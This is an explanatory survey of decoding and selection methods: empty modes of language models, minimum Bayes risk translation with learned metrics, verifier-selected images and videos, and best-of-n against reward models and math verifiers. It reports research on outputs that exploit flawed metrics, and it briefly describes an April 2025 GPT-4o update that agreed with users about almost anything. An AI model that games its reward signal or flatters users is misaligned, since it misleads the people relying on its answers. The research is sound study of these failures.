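Yoshida and colleagues found the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers trained to follow instructions. They adapted Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to use less memory and ran it on 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
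| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

For one prompt in 13, Guanaco's most probable answer (its mode) is empty, although sampling almost never produces an empty answer. Training on full responses made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Many of the non-empty modes were good answers, but others failed in ways that the translation models' modes had not. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's often repeated only part of it. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder "nooutput" in angle brackets. Whether a mode was empty depended a lot on the kind of prompt. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended requests.

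Yoshida and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-2 model to add a fifth sentence to four-sentence stories. The most probable ending was empty for 28.7 percent of 1,571 stories. In one of them, a girl who loves the night sky gets a telescope from her father. The empty ending had a probability of about 4 in 10,000. The most probable ending of exactly seven tokens, "Sarah loved her new telescope", had a probability of about 2 in 10,000 and matched the human author's ending word for word. In a random sample of 30 endings that were each the most probable at a fixed length, all were grammatical and fitted their stories.

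### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues' example of 20 good translations and 10 worthless outputs is one case of a general rule. With N equally good outputs, M equally likely bad ones and a fraction ε of bad training examples, a perfect model has a bad mode when

ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which is the same as ε > M/(M + N)

For the translations, this gives the threshold of one third. Now suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper. If a writer can make 100 independent choices between two equally good wordings, there are 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If there are still only 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to about 8 in 10³⁰.

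No real data set is that clean. If one training example in a trillion were bad, each of the ten bad outputs would have a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract less than 10⁻³⁰. A perfect model's most probable output would therefore be a bad one, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws. Bad outputs can be the most probable because there are so few of them. An empty answer or a copy of the prompt can take only one form, so all of its probability goes to a single text.

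Noise that can take many forms has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of equally likely 100-word stories in which every word has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. Samples from a perfect model would contain ten errors on average, and the chance of a story with none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of an error in every word.) But the most probable text has no errors, because replacing a correct word with a misspelled one makes a story at least nine times less probable. Searching for that text therefore gives better results than sampling in this case.

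Sampling and search therefore fail on different kinds of noise. Low temperatures and nucleus sampling protect against noise like spelling errors by cutting back unlikely tokens, but they don't help when the most probable text is itself bad.

### The dispute over the cause

Eikema and Aziz argue that the mode is the wrong target, because a single output with a tiny share of the probability is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Holtzman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that people avoid stating the obvious, so good text regularly contains words that are hard to predict. Larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to change that. This view explains why sampling works well with models whose modes are absurd, and why beam search text is so much more probable than human text. It doesn't explain why the most probable story endings of a given length are so good.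 A tiny share of the probability also can't be the whole objection to the mode, since any particular good answer of normal length has a tiny share too.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to faulty learning. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop as rarely as its teacher does. Faulty learning also explains why larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family. Even Yoshida and colleagues accept faulty learning as the explanation for their story model, which gave empty endings a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000 although the stories it trained on were much cleaner than typical translation data. They suspect that this tendency was left over from GPT-2's original training. But better learning can't remove a bad mode that comes from the data.

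Yoshida and colleagues' main explanation is contaminated data, which fits the copied sentences that Ott and colleagues found in translation. It also explains the link with open-ended questions. Yoshida's thesis on the same work, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), compared the modes with ordinary samples and found that Alpaca's and Guanaco's empty modes occurred mainly for prompts whose sampled answers were individually improbable, as they are when many answers are possible.

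Training data seems to affect repetition as well. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that repetition in the output closely tracked repetition in the training text. The experiment did not measure how much a model's size and design contribute.

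These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different advice. If a few junk outputs are more probable than many good ones, searching for probable text should work once something removes the junk. Yoshida and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by combining beam search with a classifier that estimated whether a partial answer would turn out well. Human raters preferred the resulting answers in 55 percent of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5 percent. However, the classifier was trained on a reward model's scores, so some of the improvement may come from adding a second measure of quality rather than from removing junk.

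The length of the text may matter more. The fixed-length modes that turned out well had at most 12 tokens, which leaves little room for repetition. Zhang and colleagues fixed the length of their continuations at 30 tokens, and the most probable ones were still repetitive.

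## Translations and images chosen by learned quality metrics

If a model's own probability is a poor guide to quality, a program can sample several outputs from the model and use a different scorer to choose among them. By about 2020, translation researchers had promising scorers such as BLEURT and COMET, which are neural networks trained on human ratings to grade translations. Like BLEU, these metrics compare a translation with a human reference, but they can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference.

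A translation system in use has no reference translation to compare its output with. Quality estimation metrics score a translation from the source sentence alone, so a program can use them for ordinary best-of-n. Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) instead uses the model's other samples in place of the reference.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The program draws n samples and returns the candidate h with the highest average similarity to them:

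average similarity of h = (1/n) × [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the samples and u is the metric. The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected loss when the right answer is unknown. Translations to which the model assigns higher probability appear more often among the samples, so they have more weight in the average.

Suppose the samples are three of the earlier translations of the Bern sentence, and a metric gives these invented similarities from 0 to 100:

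| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Today no train drives to Bern. | 70, 30 | 50 |
| There is no train to Bern today. | 70, 40 | 55 |
| No train. | 30, 40 | 35 |

Comparing each candidate with itself as well would add the same amount to every average. The program returns the good translation, even though "No train." is the most probable of the three. The method also partly protects against the made-up sentence about snow, because few other samples would mention snow.

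Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, applied the method to 1,000 samples per sentence, which takes a million comparisons for each sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors in the results, counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The table gives the results for English to German, with BLEURT scores from the newer of two versions:

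| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with older BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Selecting with BLEURT removed about a fifth of the error points. With the newer version, major errors of inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. The selected translations were far less probable than the beam search ones, with an average log-probability of −24.4 compared with −11.5. Error points fell from 0.35 to 0.27 for German to English, but only the English–German gains were statistically significant.

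The gain was real, but BLEURT's scores overstated it. The translations selected using BLEURT scored higher on that metric than the human translation, although the professionals gave them more than four times as many error points as the human translation.

### Cases where selection lowered quality

In two variations on this experiment, translations scored higher than beam search outputs on the metric used to select them, but human raters scored them lower. Professional translators rated the outputs from 0 to 6. Beam search averaged 4.47, and MBR with the newer BLEURT averaged 4.67. When Freitag and colleagues used two quality-estimation versions of COMET to select from the same 1,000 samples, the selected translations averaged 4.05 and 3.44. Some were unrelated to the source sentence. One of these metrics still scored its selections at 60.6, compared with 36.0 for beam search and 39.7 for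 a human translation.

Freitag and colleagues suggest that the pool of samples included some very bad translations, and that a quality-estimation metric scores each sample separately. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the samples with one another, so an unrelated sentence gets a low average score even if the quality-estimation metric would have rated it highly.

That protection depends on the model that produces the samples. With a translation model about a quarter of the size, MBR raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. The smaller model's samples were worse both as candidates and as substitutes for references. By BLEURT alone, the weaker candidates mattered more. The large model's candidates scored 76.2 when the small model supplied the references, while the small model's candidates scored 73.0 with references from the large model.

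None of these human ratings cover several sample sizes, so they don't show at what size quality began to fall. For the large model, BLEURT scores were still rising at 1,000 samples, but BLEURT was also used to select the translations, so the rise doesn't show whether they were still improving.

### Errors in numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) selected translations with a metric to find out what the metric misses. They trained one model to translate German to English and another to translate English to German, and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They then ran MBR separately with BLEU, chrF++ (which counts matching short sequences of characters and words) and two versions of COMET.

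When Amrhein and Sennrich read the translations that COMET selected, they noticed wrong numbers and names. In one, the year a musician left a band changed from 1970 to 1980. In several such cases, COMET selected a translation with the wrong number even though most of the samples had the right one. To measure number errors at scale, they compared the numbers in each source sentence with those in its translation, then checked every mismatch by hand to exclude harmless ones such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

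| Metric used for selection | Numbers that were genuinely wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

Translations of people's names showed a similar weakness. From English to German, the score for matching the names in the reference was 70.0 percent for beam search, 62.4 percent for selection with chrF++, and 54.2 and 53.3 percent for selection with the two versions of COMET.

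The cause was that the metric penalized a wrong number less than a misspelled noun. Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to human translations and recorded how much the 2020 version's average similarity fell. From German to English, replacing a whole number lowered it by 0.064 points on average, while changing a single letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore score higher than one with the right year and a spelling mistake. The imbalance remained when they used two human translations as references instead of the samples, so poor references were not the only cause.

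An earlier test had missed the problem. It compared COMET's scores for a correct translation and a copy with swapped numbers, and the correct one usually scored higher. When two candidates differ only in a number, even a tiny penalty for the error ranks them correctly. Sampled candidates differ in many ways, and the other differences outweigh that penalty. Beam search output also contained fewer wrong numbers, so the flaw does less harm when COMET only grades that output.

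Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 additional examples that contained wrong numbers and names and had lowered scores. Choosing translations with the retrained metric got more numbers right, but still fewer than choosing them with BLEU. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers too similarly for a little extra training to correct. Their experiments cover one language pair and one family of metrics, and their translation models were not the best available at the time.

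### Judging with a metric that did not select

The metric used to select outputs can't also be used to measure the improvement, because selection favors outputs that the metric overrates. Researchers usually judge the results with other metrics and with people. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with a quality-estimation metric called KIWI22 and evaluates them with BLEU and four other metrics, plus human ratings for English to Japanese.

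Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metric scores with human ratings. The metric used for selection scored the selected translations too high, and so did other neural metrics. Selecting with several metrics together reduced the bias.

A second metric can overstate the gain if it makes the same errors as the first. BLEURT and COMET, for example, were both trained on ratings collected at the same series of translation competitions. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference. It found that interference strongly distorts the scores of individual translations even when the metric used to evaluate them is only related to the one used to select them. This weakens some of the evidence the reranking study can provide, because XCOMET, one of the metrics it used for evaluation,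 belongs to the same family as KIWI22. The paper also proposes a corrected score, which ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs in a 2024 competition.

An unrelated metric can err in the other direction and give better translations lower scores. When Freitag and colleagues selected translations with the newer BLEURT, BLEU fell by nearly nine points, although professional translators found fewer errors. The score fell because the selected translations used different words from the reference. Disagreement between two metrics is therefore a reason to ask human raters, but it does not by itself prove that the selection exploited a flaw in the learned metric.

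### Images selected by different verifiers

Image generators show the same pattern with scorers that measure clearly different things. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 195 images for each of 200 prompts with the model Infinity-2B and selected the best one according to each of three scorers. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches the prompt. Aesthetic Score rates visual appeal regardless of the prompt. ImageReward is a reward model that predicts which images people prefer.

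| Selected by | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| CLIPScore | 5.88 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| ImageReward | 6.05 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.31 | 0.72 | 1.16 |

Selecting images with each verifier raised that verifier's own score most. Selecting for visual appeal gave images that matched their prompts less well, and selecting for prompt match gave less attractive images. The ImageReward selections lost almost nothing on the other two measures, so this trade-off is not inevitable. The combined ranking improved all three scores, but each by less than its specialised verifier did.

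Most of the damage had occurred by 54 images, and larger budgets added little. With Aesthetic Score as the verifier, going from 54 to 390 images raised that score from 6.92 to 7.19 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.68 to 0.67. Riise and colleagues also tried a form of beam search, which suits this model because the model draws an image in 13 steps from coarse to fine. The search completes several versions of each partial image, scores them, and continues from the best. With 390 images, it raised Aesthetic Score to 7.75. ImageReward, the preference score, was 0.95, about the same as without selection, so the more effective search for visual appeal did not lower it further.

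All of these numbers come from models, so they don't show how people would weigh an image's appeal against its accuracy. A separate benchmark measures accuracy more directly by checking specific features of the images. Selecting for visual appeal lowered the score for spatial relations, such as which object is on the left, from 0.26 to 0.23, and the score for textures from 0.61 to 0.58. Selecting with ImageReward raised the texture score to 0.74 but the spatial score only to 0.27. Selecting with LLaVA-OneVision, a much larger model that can answer questions about images, raised the spatial score to 0.36. The samples therefore included images with more accurate spatial relations, but ImageReward seldom selected them.

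### Available and selected videos

Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling Headroom Is Not Selection Gain*, measured this gap between what sampling makes available and what selection obtains. In one experiment, the video generator Wan2.2-5B produced up to 16 candidates for each of 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a test of whether videos follow the physics of a given scene. The table compares the average test score of the videos that each method selected:

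| Selection method | 4 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| VideoReward | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| Proprio | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Reconstruction | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| Least motion | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| Best available | 35.1 | 44.3 |

VideoReward is a preference model for videos. Proprio measures how much a slight change to a video affects the generator's own predictions. The reconstruction method adds noise to a video and checks whether the generator can recover the original. The last row shows what a perfect judge would obtain.

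Quadrupling the number of candidates raised the best available score by 9.2 points, while the score of VideoReward's selections stayed close to that of unselected videos. The selections' score declined slightly, but well within the uncertainty, so quality levelled off rather than fell. A graph of coverage, the score of the best available video, would have made the larger budget look like a great success.

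Jiang and colleagues relate the two quantities with a simple formula. Suppose that the verifier's score S and the true quality Q both follow a standard normal distribution, and that their correlation is ρ:

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × E

E is random noise independent of S. Choosing the candidate with the highest S leaves the expected value of E at zero, so that candidate's expected quality is ρ times the expected maximum of S. Q and S follow the same distribution, so their maximums have the same expected value. Selecting by S therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain, however many candidates there are.

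With a verifier correlation of 0.3, the best of 4 candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the one the verifier selects averages 0.31. With 16 candidates, the averages rise to 1.77 and 0.53. In this model, even a weak verifier keeps improving the output as the pool grows, as long as the correlation is positive and doesn't change.

VideoReward seems to have recovered a smaller share of the possible gain over unselected videos when it had more candidates to choose from. The share was about 7 percent with 4 candidates and less than 1 percent with 16, although noise in the data makes both figures uncertain. Across the methods and pool sizes that Jiang and colleagues tested, the measured correlation explained 63 percent of the variation in the share of the possible gain that selection recovered.

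They also separated the two effects for a selector that relied on records from other scenes. With 16 candidates instead of 4, it gained 2.75 points from better candidates but lost 3.36 points from poorer choices. The net loss of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from no change.

Choosing the video with the least motion worked better than any of the three more elaborate methods in the table, and it improved with a larger pool. But the rule may suit this test better than it suits physics in general. For a robotics benchmark, Jiang and colleagues had to reward motion instead. On a third benchmark, a selector that combined low motion with past results scored 0.399, compared with 0.413 for always using the best single source of candidates.

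A larger pool helped when the selector had access to the scene's real future, which a deployed system would not have. The Physics-IQ score then rose from 32.2 with 4 candidates to 37.0 with 16.

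## Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward model

Unlike a translation metric, the reward model behind a chat assistant has to score answers to almost any request, and it is harder to define what makes those answers good. Developers therefore train reward models on comparisons, since people generally find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade each one consistently.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

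Most commonly, developers sample several answers to the same request from one language model. A person or another model then picks out a better and a worse one, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single number, r. Training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer won the comparison:

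P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner. If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins. A model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.693. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of answers like the winners and lowers those of answers like the losers.

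Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The comparisons consist mostly of ordinary samples, so they contain little information about the kind of answer that turns up once in 10,000 draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) attributes best-of-n's tendency to overoptimize to unreliable scores for such answers.

### A large reward model in place of people

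Researchers need to measure quality at many values of n to find out when it starts to fall, and collecting enough human judgments would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions.

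Gao and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to generate pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and they labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10 percent for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score alone and treated the gold score of the selected answer as its true quality. They set the average score of plain samples to zero and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

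The table shows what best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Samples drawn (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
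| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The program found the right answer with 10 samples, then replaced it with wrong answers that had higher proxy scores. The gold score for a single question jumps up and down, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. The gold model, whose scores define "true quality" in this experiment, also makes an error in the last row, where it scores the pothole above the sponge.

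### How far selection moves the outputs

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence from plain sampling. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability.

For best-of-n, this average depends only on n. Suppose no two answers have the same proxy score, and let u be the share of plain samples that score lower than a given answer. For a plain sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n × uⁿ⁻¹.

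The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Over the selected answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 1.40 for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds less divergence than going from 10 to 1,000. The formula overstates the divergence if many of the samples are identical. For example, a generator that always gives the same answer has a true divergence of zero at any n.

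Since u is at most 1, the factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under plain sampling. A bad answer with a 2 percent chance under plain sampling has at most a 32 percent chance of being selected when n is 16, however much the reward model overrates it.

### The fitted curve and its peak

The average gold score R followed a simple formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

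R(d) = d × (α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the losses grow. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using only results up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) Quality returns to the level of plain sampling at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

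With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and log n is about 5, so n is about 150. Quality returns to zero at d = 4, where log n is about 17 and n is about 24 million.

| Samples drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
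| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first few samples bring most of the gain, and performance then declines slowly. The program does about as well with 60,000 samples as with four.

The peak's position is very sensitive to the two constants, because n grows exponentially with the square of d. If β is 0.15 instead of 0.25, the peak moves from about 150 samples to about 180,000. A developer who never draws more than 64 samples would see only improvement in either case, and couldn't tell from those results how many more samples would bring a decline.

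### Reward model size, data and generator size

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count, so one can predict the peak for other sizes. The constant for losses, β, was smaller for larger proxies. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training from human feedback, that the gold scores of larger proxies peak later and fall more gently.

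More training comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the pattern was less regular than for size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. With 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out data was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for always predicting even odds. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss resist overoptimization equally well, whether they reached it through size or data.

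The proxy was about as easy to exploit with a better generator. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers before any selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. In best-of-n, equal divergence means equal n, so a developer who switches to a better generator shouldn't expect the safe number of samples to change much. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only two sizes.

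### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also maximises a reward model's score, but by changing the generator. The training program samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the generator's individual samples score highly without selection.

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted it:

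R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope would be infinite there.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak and to go past it, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. Best-of-n only reweights answers that the original generator already gives, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the generator that the previous step produced, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

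Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. If training switched a generator from American to British spelling, for example, the divergence would increase while both scores might stay the same. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

The methods look much more alike when their gold scores are plotted against the proxy score. However, reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. A rising proxy score is thus a warning sign with both methods, whereas a KL limit that is safe for one doesn't carry over to the other.

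Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty let the generator reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. The penalty can still prevent damage, and Lambert describes it as the main control in practice. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

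### Limits of the synthetic experiment

The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3-style networks, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The proxies also learned from perfectly consistent labels, while real people disagree with one another and sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The experiment therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

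The second gap can cause trouble in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users about almost anything, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, OpenAI had given too much weight during reinforcement learning to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on benchmarks and users in the trial preferred it, but expert testers felt that something was off.

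All the models in the experiment date from 2022 or earlier, and nearly all the results come from one set of instructions. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions using web searches, but they did not test other kinds of tasks.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design in 2025 with openly available models. Their gold model, AlpacaRM, was trained on human preferences, and their proxies had 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of them. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. In others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

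They also built an artificial proxy that equalled the true reward for most of 60,000 answers to one prompt, but among the highest-scoring few percent, the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. The true reward of the answer best-of-n selected still eventually fell as n increased. If the faulty region is the top 5 percent, the selected answer is more likely than not to come from it once n reaches 14, and at n = 50 the chance is 92 percent. Such a fault would barely show up in a test of the reward model's average accuracy.

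### Accuracy curves on mathematics problems

Mathematics problems with known answers don't require a gold model, because a program can check the selected answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and averaged the results over 50 random subsets for each n. On the GSM8K school problems, they used OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, to select answers from several generators. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

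By 8,192 samples, selecting with OASST was worse than plain sampling. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from plain sampling, so −12 percent would mean a drop from 50 to 44 percent correct.

| Generator | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
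| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

With the other three reward models, accuracy was still higher at 8,192 samples than with plain sampling. It could have peaked at a smaller number of samples, but for some combinations of task, generator and reward model, it kept rising over the whole range. To see why, Huang and colleagues looked at the scores for one GSM8K problem. With ArmoRM, the best-scoring correct answer scored higher than any wrong answer, so a large enough sample always led to a correct answer.

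Size alone doesn't explain the differences. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the 3-billion-parameter reward model raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 42 percent, while the 8-billion-parameter one raised it by only 22 percent. OASST's effect also varied with the generator. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH by 20 percent but made no clear difference to Phi-3-Mini's. On open-ended requests, where another language model judged the responses, the results were too noisy to separate the methods reliably.

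The GSM8K decline that Yu and colleagues measured also came from OASST. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5 percent to 8.5 percent at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Many of those tasks offer only a few possible answers, so 1.7 percent is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may therefore come from answers in a format the grading program did not accept.

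One of their examples shows what the reward model overrated. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The solution that OASST ranked first of 1,000 has neat numbered steps, but it halves David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, so it gives the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. It also ignores the required answer format. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution ranked 976th.

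### Tests with newer reward models

OASST is an old, small reward model, so its failures might not generalize to current ones. Yu and colleagues also tested two small models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. GSM8K accuracy again rose and then fell with both models, and neither did as well as OASST.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) found in a larger test that the problem persists with better reward models. It used six top-ranked reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to score 10,000 answers to each problem from four collections of mathematics and programming tasks, for 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Coverage rose quickly with n, but accuracy after selection often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, depending on the reward model,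 the generator and the task.

Correct answers had higher average scores than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, so a few of them could get the highest scores. The decline was particularly common with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, one of the highest-ranked models. The answers came from older generators, such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the test doesn't show how often current generators produce wrong answers that score this highly.

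The ranking that Yano and colleagues used still helps in choosing a reward model. It comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the average performance of best-of-n with that model on other tasks. But a reward model can outperform its rivals at a moderate n and still make answers worse at a larger n.

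## Mathematical solutions chosen by trained verifiers

For mathematics problems with known answers, developers can train a scorer, called a verifier, on solutions that a program has marked right or wrong, so they don't need people's preferences. The verifier is trained to predict correctness directly, but its scores on new problems are still estimates because it has no answer key for them.

### The turning point at 400 samples

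In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K school math problems and used them to test this approach. They trained GPT-3 models to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels, and used best-of-n with 100 samples on each new problem. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better this way than a 175-billion-parameter generator that wrote one solution per problem.

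The accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter system rose with the number of samples up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point, the risk of finding "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier outweighs the benefit of more candidates. These solutions are ordinary mistakes that the verifier overrates, not deliberate attempts to deceive it.

In one of their examples, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff should get 80. The solution that the smaller verifier ranked first makes such a mistake. It multiplies correctly but takes the 100 dollars as Brad's share, so it gives Jeff 400.

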